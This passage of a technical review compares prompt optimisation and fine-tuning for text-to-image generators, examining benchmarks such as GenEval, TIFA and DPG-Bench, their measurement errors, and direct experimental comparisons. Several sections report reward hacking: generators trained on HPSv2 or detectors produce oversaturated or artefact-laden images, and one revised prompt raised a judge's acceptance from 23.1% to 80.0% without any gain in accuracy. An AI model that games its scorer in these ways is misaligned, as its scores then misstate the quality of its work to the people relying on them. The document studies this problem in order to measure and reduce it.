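| DSG | Like TIFA, but a question about an object's colour counts only if the object is there |
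| DPG-Bench | Similar questions about long, dense prompts |
| VQAScore | One question, "Does this image show…?", scored by the model's probability of answering yes |
| GenEval | An object detector checks objects, counts and positions, and CLIP checks colours, for 553 short prompts |
| GenEval 2 | One question for each object, attribute, count and relation in 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 requirements |

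The questions in *TIFA* (2023) cover 4,000 prompts. Their reliability depends on both the language model, which may leave out a requirement, and the vision-language model, which may misread the picture, as it did with OPT2I's teacups. *DynEval* (2026) collects images whose TIFA and DPG-Bench scores differ greatly from human scores. DPG-Bench scores also have limited room to rise, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 model, already scores about 84 out of 100.

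GenEval has the best-documented problems. When it came out in 2023, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues checked it again with 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators. These are some of their results, as percentages of images judged correct:

| Generator | Raw prompt: GenEval | Raw prompt: people | Rewritten: GenEval | Rewritten: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
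| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's error grew from 3 points for SDXL to almost 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Its detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It missed the dining table in a modern generator's good picture of one and detected a bench instead. The test is also saturated, since human judges scored four of the eight generators in the study at about 95% or more with rewritten prompts.

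GenEval's errors understate the benefit of prompt rewriting for one model and overstate it for another. Rewriting improved FLUX.1-dev by 22.2 points in human evaluation but only 16.7 on GenEval. For Qwen-Image, the gain was 2.4 points in human evaluation and 5.8 on GenEval.

The detector's errors also affect fine-tuning. People judged 93% of Gemini's images correct, yet the detector accepted only 75%. Flow-GRPO raises a much older generator to 95% by training on the same detector, and some of that gain probably comes from learning to draw objects in ways the detector recognises. The same may apply to rewriters trained on GenEval's scorer, such as SCOPE.

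*EPIC* (2026) found further signs of drift. GenEval had rejected 227 of its system's images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only rejected images, so it doesn't show how many incorrect images GenEval accepted.

GenEval 2 is much harder. In Kamath and colleagues' study, people judged that no generator met every requirement in more than 35.8% of its images. The researchers estimate this automatically with the geometric mean of the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to the correct answer for each requirement. If the probabilities for three requirements are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, so one clear failure lowers the score sharply. Given a randomly chosen correct image and a randomly chosen incorrect one, this score ranks the correct image higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and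 91.6% for TIFA.

The absolute scores are still too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 by this measure and 31.0 by human judgement. The test was not saturated in Lin and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where the best score was 0.50, but its agreement with human judgement could also decline for newer generators. When Kamath and colleagues tried three vision-language models of different ages as the judge for VQAScore, each model's scores matched human judgement well for generators released before it and less well for later ones. Asking separate questions reduced this decline but did not eliminate it.

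### When training exploits the score

A scorer's errors do more damage once a method starts to optimise the score. If the scorer overrates some images relative to others, training makes those images more common, which is how reward hacking begins. An error that is the same for every image does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a model from early 2025, separately on four rewards:

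- HPSv2, for human preference.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the images were also rated by other scorers throughout. Each reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPSv2 raised measures of attractiveness but made objects and their arrangement worse. Its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200, and the images became unnaturally colourful. Training on the object detector or ORM produced simple scenes with one obvious object in the middle, and attractiveness fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colours were still too strong.

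Under every reward, the images also contained structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why training did not remove them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, with one image clean and the other visibly flawed. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, and LAION aesthetics did so in only 42%. ImageReward did best among the rewards designed for human preference, at 68% with ties counted as half. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still detects a bent racket as a racket.

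Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is

R = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

so probabilities of 0.2 for yes and 0.6 for no give 0.75. The model itself needs no training. A program instead improves the wording of the question, using about 200 example images. It finds the images that the current wording gets wrong, has a language model work out why and rewrite the question, and keeps the best versions. The remedy for a fine-tuning problem is therefore itself a product of prompt optimisation. On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward reached 80%, although the other scorers had not been tuned to spot artefacts.

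Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o graded the results on WISE, a test of prompts that need world knowledge. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
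| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The HPSv2 row shows clear reward hacking, since the images became more attractive but less realistic and matched their prompts slightly less well. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but lowered the aesthetic score somewhat. Training on ORM or on the combined rewards improved both realism and aesthetics even without ArtifactReward. On the smaller 1-billion-parameter model, every reward improved realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. Either the damage depends on the reward and the model, or GPT-4o overlooks many of the same artefacts as the rewards do. Hong and colleagues' evidence would be stronger if people had graded these images too.

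*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes different side effects. By step 780, a generator trained with a faster version of Flow-GRPO had begun to add people nobody had asked for and to drift towards an animated style. The paper reports that a KL penalty and limits on the size of each update delayed these problems. Its reward model also tended to score a beautiful image with a small mistake above a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly, so the paper recommends combining it with a separate measure of prompt fidelity.

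A fixed penalty for one known fault may leave the generator free to exploit others, so another approach keeps updating the reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains the reward model alongside the generator to tell generated images from good reference images, so a trick that works early in training should become less effective later. People preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's for quality 70% of the time with PickScore as the starting reward, and for aesthetics 85.3% of the time with a lettering reward. Some bias from the original rewards remained, as training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

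### Is prompt optimisation exposed too?

A prompt can also exploit a scorer's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) finds that such errors can be exploited whether a language model is optimised by changing weights, selecting among outputs or revising prompts. In one example, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by getting the model to use words that the judge tended to accept. The model's accuracy at finding defects did not change.

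It may seem that a frozen generator limits the damage, because it can only produce pictures it could already draw. For best-of-n selection, there is a precise limit. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.20 for the best of eight. Every candidate is an ordinary output, so selection can only favour the scorer's mistakes among those eight. Wahi points out that no comparable figure follows from the length of a prompt. One added line can change the output drastically, while a long addition may do very little. A small change can also do harm if it makes an output that fools the scorer much more common.

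Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *MIRA* that even with the generator frozen, optimising the starting noise can raise a score while making the image worse. They used an existing method to optimise the noise for an aesthetic score with the prompt "an image of a fly". The score rose, but the picture no longer showed a fly. When they rewarded darkness, the images turned almost black and a requested white cat disappeared. Limiting the change to the noise did not prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method instead penalises a measure of how far the finished images drift from the generator's usual output. People preferred its images to those of the existing method in 80.3% of comparisons.

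Optimised noise can be unlike anything the generator received in training, whereas a rewritten prompt is usually ordinary text, so it is less likely to make the generator produce malformed pictures. Rewriting can still change what the picture shows. Kim and colleagues used a language model to check rewritten prompts for changes of meaning. It found none in prompts from RATTPO, which is explicitly instructed to preserve meaning. On the prompts used for the DSG test, it found changes in style, objects, attributes, counts or relations in 7.8% to 15.6% of Promptist's rewrites, depending on the kind of change. The language model compared only the texts, so it could not detect a requirement that stayed in the prompt but disappeared from the image.

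RATTPO's DSG score rose only three quarters as much when a different model answered the questions as it did with the model used as judge in the search. By this measure, most of the gain was real, but about a quarter may have come from the judge, so a paper that used only the search's own judge would have overstated the gain.

Neither test detects unrequested style. A rewriter that adds a sunset to every landscape may keep every requirement and get high scores from every scorer, but still annoy the user. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measures such tendencies by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about each image's style, independently of the user's prompt. This check is as useful for a fine-tuned generator, because its stylistic tendencies don't appear in any text.

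The evidence suggests that prompt optimisation mainly risks omitting what the user asked for or adding unwanted content, while fine-tuning can also degrade how the model renders images. None of these studies optimised both prompts and weights for the same reward and then had people count the artefacts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Reward models that check what they see

One way to make hacking harder is a reward model that is better at checking what an image contains. HPSv3 started from a vision-language model that could do this well, but Su and colleagues found that training on human preferences had eroded the skill. They compared reward models on human preferences and on visual understanding, which they tested with pairs of correct and incorrect captions for the same image. The figures are percentages correct:

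| Scorer | Human preferences | Visual understanding | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Model from which HPSv3 started | 56.6 | 89.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 63.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 53.6 | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.2 |
| Su and colleagues' model | 66.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 71.7 |

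They trace the loss to the preference pairs. Any reward can be split into a part that depends only on the image and a part that depends on how well the image fits the prompt:

r(image, prompt) = a(image) + f(image, prompt)

In an ordinary preference pair, images A and B share a prompt, and the difference in reward is

[ a(A) − a(B) ] + [ f(A, prompt) − f(B, prompt) ]

If the preferred image is also the more attractive one, a preference model can learn to choose it by attractiveness alone and ignore the prompt. Su and colleagues therefore added CrossPairs, each of which matches one image with two prompts, only one of them correct. Because the image is the same for both prompts, the model can succeed only by checking it against the words. They built the pairs from existing datasets about counting, colours and positions, for example by changing a correct count by one. CrossPairs made up just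 under a quarter of the training data. When trained without them, the same model predicted human preferences equally accurately, but its visual understanding score fell from 85.3% to 78.4%.

A generator trained on HPSv3 drew a photorealistic portrait on a black background when asked for a flat vector logo on a white one. When the new reward model chose the best of 50 images from FLUX.1-schnell, the GenEval score reached 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. This lead is modest and depends on GenEval's unreliable detector. The new model also led on average in a second test of colours, positions and counts.

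UnifiedReward-Think writes out a chain of reasoning before scoring, but this did not help in these tests. Its developers trained it only to compare two images. When Su and colleagues used it to rate one image at a time, as most reinforcement learning requires, it predicted human preferences less accurately than CLIP and took much longer than the other scorers. Their own model improved because of its training data.

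### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning requires judging every image against the original prompt, as Kamath and colleagues do even when the generator receives a rewritten one.

The final scorer should be one that neither side used in training or selection, and it should not have been trained on the same data as either side. PickScore, for instance, is a poor judge of Diffusion-DPO because both were trained on Pick-a-Pic. A second judge from another model family is a useful check. In *UniGenBench++*, two such judges agreed on the top three generators and their order. Methods that optimise the same reward can also be compared at a similar score on that reward. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained each method until its aesthetic score approached 6.0, then compared the other scores to show what each had lost in reaching that level.

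A fair comparison gives prompting and fine-tuning the same computing budget. For prompting, this includes running the rewriter and generating any images that the search rejects. For fine-tuning, it includes the training run, and the computation this adds per image depends on how many images people later generate. Kim and colleagues gave each search method the same number of prompts and timed them all on the same type of graphics processor. Another useful baseline is to use the same budget to generate images from the raw prompt with extra seeds and keep the best one.

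Several seeds per prompt are necessary because chance alone can produce the gains that many papers report. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the random error of a prompt-fidelity score based on one image per prompt was about 2.4 points for FLUX.2 Klein. Averaging four seeds reduced it to 1.2, but two versions would still have to differ by about 3.3 points for the gap to clearly exceed this noise. Using the same prompts for both methods makes the comparison more precise, because easy and difficult prompts then affect both equally. Abdulrahman and colleagues report confidence intervals for such paired differences, and they removed training prompts that overlapped with their tests.

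Human raters should make the final judgement, at least on a sample of images. They need to see the raw prompt, and they should judge fidelity and attractiveness separately, since a method can improve one while worsening the other. The write-up should give the number of raters and prompts, how ties were handled and how often the raters agreed.

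## Direct comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning

Few experiments compare prompt optimisation and fine-tuning on the same generator using the same scoring method. Most of those that do come from papers that propose a new method and include the other approach as a baseline, so the two approaches rarely get equal effort.

### Tuning for one prompt at a time

Ye and colleagues compared IPGO with seven alternatives on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including prompt rewriters and fine-tuned generators. Adjusting every number in the vectors that IPGO adds around the prompt could make the optimisation unstable, so the method builds them from a few shared ingredients:

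V = R₂ · R₁ · E · Z

Each column of V is one added vector. The columns of E are a small set of basis vectors, Z sets how much of each to mix in, and R₁ and R₂ rotate the result by two adjustable angles. The vectors before the prompt (the prefix) and those after it (the suffix) each have their own set of these. The reward's gradient passes back through the frozen generator to E, Z and the angles.

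Three constraints keep the added vectors from overwhelming the prompt. The basis vectors must have length one and be perpendicular to each other, so that none duplicates another. The mixing amounts must stay between −1 and 1. The average of the whole sequence must equal the average of the prompt's own vectors, which means the added vectors must have that same average.

The test used 900 prompts: 300 photo captions, 300 prompts people wrote for Stable Diffusion, and 300 from Pick-a-Pic. Each column below comes from a separate round of optimisation for that score.

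| Method | What it changes | CLIP alignment | Attractiveness | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | Nothing | 0.2579 | 5.17 | 0.2698 |
| Promptist | Words | 0.2503 | 5.67 | 0.2624 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Words | 0.2502 | 5.27 | 0.2673 |
| DPO-Diff | Negative prompt | 0.2866 | 4.26 | 0.2480 |
| DRaFT-1 | Generator | 0.2965 | 5.68 | 0.2689 |
| DDPO | Generator | 0.2796 | 5.56 | 0.2739 |
| TextCraftor | Text encoder | 0.2965 | 5.84 | 0.2829 |
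| IPGO | Added vectors | 0.3024 | 6.02 | 0.2859 |

Promptist made the images more attractive but less aligned with the prompt, and it scored lower on HPSv2 than the raw prompts. DDPO, which fine-tunes the generator by reinforcement learning, improved attractiveness, alignment and HPSv2. DRaFT-1, which backpropagates the reward through the last denoising step, improved attractiveness and alignment but not HPSv2. The best results came from changing the text vectors, either directly or by training the encoder.

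This is weak evidence that fine-tuning beats rewriting. Ye and colleagues tuned the trainable methods on one prompt at a time, usually on the same score that the table reports, and recorded the best value reached during training. The figures show how far a method can raise a score, which may have little to do with how good the image is. ChatGPT-4o, by contrast, received only an instruction that named the goal, such as making the image "more aesthetically pleasing". Promptist had learned to write prompts for an earlier generator, with a mixture of attractiveness and relevance as its goal. A fairer comparison would have included a prompt search that tried many wordings and kept the one with the highest HPSv2 score.

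The design is also unusual for fine-tuning, which normally uses thousands of prompts. In a second test, with training on batches of prompts, DRaFT-1's average alignment score was 0.173 with four prompts per batch and 0.275 with ten. The score of 0.173 is far below that of the raw prompts, so the training was probably unstable. IPGO and TextCraftor scored between 0.281 and 0.286 at both batch sizes.

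The averages also give too much weight to photo captions, which make up a third of the prompts but five of the seven groups averaged in the table. If every prompt counted equally, DRaFT-1 would score slightly above the raw prompts on HPSv2 (0.2655 against 0.2650) instead of slightly below.

### The same reward for a prompt editor and a generator

A closer match comes from a different team. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, trained a prompt editor called StruPO and compared it with a generator fine-tuned on the same reward. StruPO represents the request as a scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes and the relations between them. It works as follows:

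1. A parser turns the raw prompt into a draft graph. "A girl photographed with a Leica lens" might produce a girl and a lens.
2. The frozen generator draws one image from the raw prompt. If an object detector can't find a doubtful item such as the lens, StruPO drops it from the graph. Objects that the user clearly asked for stay in the graph even if the image lacks them.
3. A small language model reads the prompt and the graph. It decides which tokens to delete, puts the remaining ones in a new order and inserts new text between them.
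4. During training, the editor writes four versions of each prompt and the generator draws three images from each. GRPO compares the average scores, so one lucky image has less influence.

The reward combines the detector's confidence in each object, a second model's confidence in each relation, an attractiveness score and CLIP similarity. When the editor could write freely instead of making only these local changes, with the same graph and reward, the share of relations found in the images fell from 69.6% to 58.4%. The edited prompts can be clumsy. In one case, "a person with an umbrella is waiting by the building" became "a waiting by the building person with an umbrella", followed by a string of style keywords.

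For the fine-tuning side, the team used DPOK, which applies a policy gradient with a KL penalty. It started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on the same 24,000 prompts as StruPO and had the same 100 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. These are the results on 2,000 new prompts from Lexica:

| Method | Gain in attractiveness over raw prompt | Objects found | Relations found | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
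| Fixed style keywords | 0.53 | 89.5% | 59.6% | – |
| DPOK | 0.66 | 90.5% | 64.7% | 0.762 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.31 | 91.7% | 66.3% | 0.787 |
| RePrompt | 0.50 | 90.5% | 67.3% | 0.795 |
| StruPO | 0.63 | 91.8% | 69.6% | 0.789 |

Attend-and-Excite needs no training. It adjusts the latent while the generator is drawing, guided by how much attention each requested object receives.

DPOK's lead in attractiveness is only 0.03, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02. StruPO's lead of almost five points on relations is much clearer. The detectors that scored relations also supplied the training reward, but both methods trained on that reward, and StruPO also led on TIFA, which neither had used. RePrompt, a rewriter trained on other rewards, also beat DPOK on relations and TIFA, which supports this result.

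StruPO had the advantage of an extra training stage. Before reinforcement learning, it spent 80 GPU-hours learning to imitate 144,000 example edits, and DPOK had no equivalent stage. Imitation can't explain the lead by itself, since the editor found only 58.6% of relations after it, slightly fewer than with fixed keywords, but reinforcement learning may not have worked without it. DPOK also dates from 2023, and a newer method such as DiffusionNFT might have used the same 100 hours better.

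StruPO's editor also worked with other generators without retraining. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the share of relations found in the images to 62.4%, from 46.0% with fixed keywords. DPOK's learned weights work only with the generator it trained.

Fifteen people also judged StruPO's images, but only against those from other prompt methods. They compared each pair separately for attractiveness and for consistency with the original request, and a majority vote decided each of the 2,000 prompts. For consistency, StruPO won 36% of comparisons with Promptist and lost 27%. Against GPT-4o given a few example rewrites, it won 42% and lost 35%. Its margin over Promptist grew from 6 points on prompts with one relation to 16 points on those with three or more, so people notice the kind of improvement that the relation score measures. On photo captions, however, people judged VisualPrompter's images slightly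 more consistent than StruPO's (36% to 31%) but greatly preferred StruPO's for attractiveness.

### Flow-GRPO and a large rewriter

Abdulrahman and colleagues tested the released Flow-GRPO model, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval's detector, on a much broader set of prompts than it was trained for. They ran the same tests on the original generator, paired with either a 32-billion-parameter prompt rewriter or SUBTEXT's text encoder, which learned to imitate that rewriter. Except for the official GenEval score, each figure is the percentage of requirements that an AI judge found the images met.

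| | GenEval, official | GenEval, AI judge | Seven other elaboration tests | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 0.683 | 86.6 | 66.8 | 37.7 |
| 32B rewriter | – | 90.1 | 69.5 | 50.8 |
| SUBTEXT | 0.776 | 91.2 | 69.7 | 43.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.926 | 96.1 | 68.9 | 36.3 |
| Flow-GRPO with SUBTEXT | 0.938 | 96.1 | 71.5 | 42.4 |

Flow-GRPO did best on the skills it had trained for. On the seven other tests whose prompts mainly need more detail, it improved about as much as the rewriter. On prompts that require the model to infer something, it scored 1.3 points lower than before training, a small drop but larger than the margin of error. Training a generator to draw the right number of objects apparently doesn't help it work out how to depict an idiom such as "burning the midnight oil", which a large language model can already interpret.

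The rewriter had far more knowledge to draw on than Flow-GRPO, which trained a LoRA on a 2.5-billion-parameter generator with a reward for objects, counts, colours and positions. Fine-tuning with reasoning prompts and a suitable reward might do much better, so the result doesn't establish a limit for fine-tuning in general. It does show that a very large gain on GenEval can come with no gain in understanding.

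The two approaches also worked well together. SUBTEXT's encoder raised the Flow-GRPO model's reasoning score by 6.1 points, slightly more than it had raised the original generator's. The encoder and the Flow-GRPO model had been trained separately.

Abdulrahman and colleagues didn't give the full rewrites to the Flow-GRPO model, and PromptRL's results suggest that such rewrites could lower its performance. Besides the drop in its GenEval score, Wang and colleagues found that paraphrased prompts lowered Flow-GRPO's lettering accuracy from 0.89 to 0.86 and its PickScore from 23.33 to 23.13. SUBTEXT may avoid this problem because it leaves the user's wording in place, so the generator still receives the phrasing it trained on.

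Even with unfamiliar wording, the fine-tuned models scored well above an ordinary generator with the same rewriter:

| | GenEval | Lettering accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, raw prompt | 0.58 | 0.48 | 22.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, rewritten | 0.63 | 0.53 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, rewritten | 0.81 | 0.86 | 23.13 |
| DiffusionNFT, rewritten | 0.77 | 0.86 | 23.21 |

The comparison is approximate because Flow-GRPO started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompt rewriter was also a general model that had not been trained using the generator's images, whereas the fine-tuned models had been trained on scores of this kind.

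### A comparison with human judges

AI judges and detectors produced all the scores in these comparisons. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) instead had people judge images from the Flow-GRPO model and from the generator it started with. Rather than rewriting prompts, the study has the original generator draw up to 16 images from the raw prompt, and a vision-language model picks the one most likely to match. This still tests a claim that the case for better prompts relies on, that the frozen generator can already draw what people ask for.

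Bhatnagar used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Some combined familiar objects in harder ways, such as by asking for three objects or for both a colour and a position. Others named everyday objects that GenEval's detector can't recognise. Three people, who were not told which model had made each image, contributed 6,371 labels in total. A written plan specified the main test before any of the experiment's images were generated.

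In that test, the best of 16 original images was correct 9.3 percentage points less often than a single Flow-GRPO image. An image counted as correct only if both a detector and a vision-language model accepted it. When people judged the images, the gap was 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. Using a picking model almost five times as large narrowed the gap in the second check to 2.3 points, though chance may explain part of the improvement.

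The two automatic judges erred in opposite directions when measuring how much fine-tuning had helped. In the first human check, the detector measured a gap almost twice as large as the one people saw. It wrongly rejected more correct images from the original generator than from Flow-GRPO, which had trained on a similar detector. The vision-language judge found no gap, because it tended to accept the same mistakes as the vision-language model that picked the images.

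The outcome also depended heavily on whether the prompt specified where objects should be. About four fifths of the prompts didn't, and on these a person found a correct image among three from the original model about as often as a single Flow-GRPO image was correct. On the prompts that did specify positions, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, while 92% of single Flow-GRPO images were correct.

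With up to 128 attempts per prompt, Flow-GRPO solved 20 prompts that the original generator never did, and the original solved three that Flow-GRPO never did. With 1,024 attempts, the original generator solved half of the 20. This fits Zhang and Liu's finding that training mostly makes rare successes common. A concurrent study by Wang and Ying also found that the advantage of reinforcement learning on this generator shrinks or reverses with enough attempts, but it used the evaluation metric itself to pick the best image. Bhatnagar adds human labels and uses a separate model from the judges to pick images. The experiment cannot show whether a rewriter like Jiao and colleagues' would close the gap on position prompts.

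FLUX.1-dev and a Flow-GRPO version of it showed a similar gap on the same prompts, but only the automatic judges scored those images.

### Which side trained on the score

*ParetoSlider* (2026) fine-tunes a generator so that users can set the balance between competing aims, such as photorealism and a sketched look. As a prompting baseline, Gemini 3 rewrote each of 100 test prompts in three ways, one for each style and one for an even blend. The paper reports that its generator beat every baseline on automatic metrics. Gemini 3 worked from fixed templates, so this is again a comparison between a trained generator and an untrained rewriter.

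Across these experiments, the result depends largely on which side had trained on the score or on something close to it:

| Experiment and score | Prompt side trained on it? | Generator trained on it? | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGO's test, HPSv2 | No | Yes | Generator |
| PromptRL's test, GenEval | No | Yes | Generator |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | No | Yes | Generator |
| ParetoSlider's test, style | No | Yes | Generator |
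| IPGO's test, attractiveness | Yes (Promptist) | Yes | About equal |
| StruPO's test, attractiveness | Yes | Yes | Generator, narrowly |
| StruPO's test, relations | Yes | Yes | Prompts |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, seven elaboration tests | No | No | About equal |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, reasoning | No | No | Prompts |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompt optimisation whenever only the generator had been trained to improve the score being compared. When both methods had been trained to improve it, or neither had, the results were close or favoured prompt optimisation. For example, attractiveness was the main part of Promptist's training reward, and in IPGO's test Promptist's attractiveness score (5.67) matched those of the two fine-tuned generators (5.68 and 5.56), even though the generators had been trained separately on every prompt.

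Results from separate papers on FLUX.1-dev complicate this picture. In *POET*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied direct preference optimisation, a method more often used on generators in this field, to a prompt rewriter. A frozen generator draws an image from each of several rewrites, and a vision-language model compares every pair of images for quality and for how well they match the request. The rewrite with the best record becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected one. These are GenEval scores for POET and other methods on the same generator:

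| Method on FLUX.1-dev | Trained on GenEval's scorer? | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | – | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| RePrompt, rewriter | No | 0.76 |
| POET, rewriter | No | 0.79 |
| SCOPE, rewriter | Yes | 0.84 |
| PromptRL, fine-tuned generator without its rewriter | Yes | 0.94 |

On GenEval, the fine-tuned generator scores 0.10 higher than even a rewriter trained on the same scorer. The papers' scores for the raw prompts differ by up to 0.05, which could account for half of that gap. Detector errors may account for much of the rest, because a rewriter has less control than a fine-tuned generator over whether objects appear in a form the detector recognises. In Kamath and colleagues' study, people judged 95% of FLUX.1-dev's images from rewritten prompts correct, so the two approaches might score about the same with human judges on prompts as simple as GenEval's.

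POET also included human raters, who preferred its images to those from the raw prompts for quality, attractiveness and match with the request. The raters did not compare POET's images with those from a fine-tuned generator.

For current generators, the closest available comparison comes from different teams that tested the two approaches on different models using Qwen-Image-Bench. Prompt rewriting raised the overall score by 5.2 points for Swift-Image and 2.6 for Boogu's base model, while reward training raised it by 2.6 for Qwen-Image-2.0. The creativity score rose most in all three cases. The models started from different scores and Boogu's prompts were in Chinese, so these figures don't show which approach works better. However, they suggest that both still produce gains of similar size on generators released in 2026.

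## What a better prompt cannot fix

A fine-tuned generator may beat a prompt rewriter because the frozen generator can't do better with any prompt, or because the rewriter didn't find the right words. Direct comparisons seldom show which explanation is correct.

### The images a prompt can reach

A prompt doesn't determine one picture. It determines a probability distribution over pictures, and the seed picks one of them. Changing the prompt swaps one distribution for another, but the generator's weights fix the whole set of distributions on offer. Write s(p, θ) for the chance that prompt p produces an acceptable image when the weights are θ. The best result that any prompt search or rewriter could achieve is

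S(θ) = the largest value of s(p, θ) over all possible prompts p

Prompt optimisation can raise the success rate from s(p₀, θ), the rate for the raw prompt, to at most S(θ). Fine-tuning changes θ, so it creates distributions that the original generator didn't have and can raise both S(θ) and the rate for the raw prompt.

A generator that seems unable to draw something can usually draw it, but not reliably, as the late successes in Bhatnagar's tests showed.

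A bad image can have three causes. The prompt may omit something, as when someone types "a birthday card" but wants her sister's name on it. The generator may misread the wording, for example by drawing a bird for "a crane beside the river" when the user meant a machine. Or the generator may get the image wrong most of the time even though the prompt is complete and clear. Better wording can fix the first two problems but not the third, and even with the first, a rewriter can only guess at what the user left out.

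In practice it is hard to tell a misreading from a real limit, because nobody can try every prompt. If a search finds a good wording, S(θ) is at least as high as that wording's success rate. A failed search doesn't prove that S(θ) is low. For example, if 100 images from one wording all fail, that wording's success rate is probably below 3%, but an untried wording could still do better.

### An example with five apples

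Suppose someone wants a picture of exactly five apples, and the best possible prompt succeeds 30% of the time. Searching for a better prompt cannot raise that rate, but the user could generate four images from this prompt and keep a correct one. All four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so this works 76% of the time if the check for five apples is always right.

Now suppose a developer fine-tunes the generator with a reward of 1 for five apples and 0 for anything else, and a KL penalty of strength β = 0.5. In the idealised solution behind direct preference optimisation, a correct picture's probability grows by a factor of e², about 7.39, before rescaling:

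0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7) = 0.76

The success rate is again 76%, but now for each image, so the user doesn't need three extra images or a checker. Choosing the best of four images from the fine-tuned generator would raise the rate to 99.7%.

The two approaches match only because of the numbers chosen. A rarer success or a weaker penalty gives a different result:

| Success rate with the best prompt | Best of four | Fine-tuned, β = 0.5 | Fine-tuned, β = 0.25 |
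|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 36% |

When success is very rare, neither four attempts nor cautious fine-tuning helps much. Real fine-tuning can do better than this formula predicts when training on easier prompts carries over to harder ones, as it probably did for Zhang and Liu's position prompts.

Both approaches also depend on the checker's accuracy. If it accepts 90% of correct pictures but also 20% of wrong ones, the best of four pictures is correct only 58% of the time. Fine-tuning with β = 0.5 using the same checker gives 56%, because training also makes the wrongly accepted pictures more common.

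*ConceptMix++* provides real figures of this kind. It tests prompts that combine several requirements, and an image counts only if it meets all of them. Its optimiser has GPT-4o revise a prompt over five rounds in response to feedback on the images. These are the success rates for prompts with six requirements:

| Generator | Raw prompt, one image | Optimised prompt, one image | Raw prompt, best of five | Optimised prompt, best of five |
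|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 21% | 31% | 45% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 16% | 28% | 36% | 58% |

On both generators, five attempts with the raw prompt beat one attempt with the optimised prompt, and five attempts with the optimised prompt did best. If every prompt had a 16% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 57% of the time. The observed rate was only 36%, so the failures must be concentrated in certain prompts that go wrong on almost every seed.

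### Failures that survive a rewrite

Several papers on prompt optimisation describe what their own methods could not repair. For TARA, Liu and colleagues list scenes with many objects to count, rare poses and long pieces of lettering. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the generator. Their system classifies every failure it finds, so they can also report how often it kept the repaired image:

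| Failure | Share of all failures | Repaired image kept | Average gain in score when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 29.9% | 29.7% | 0.133 |
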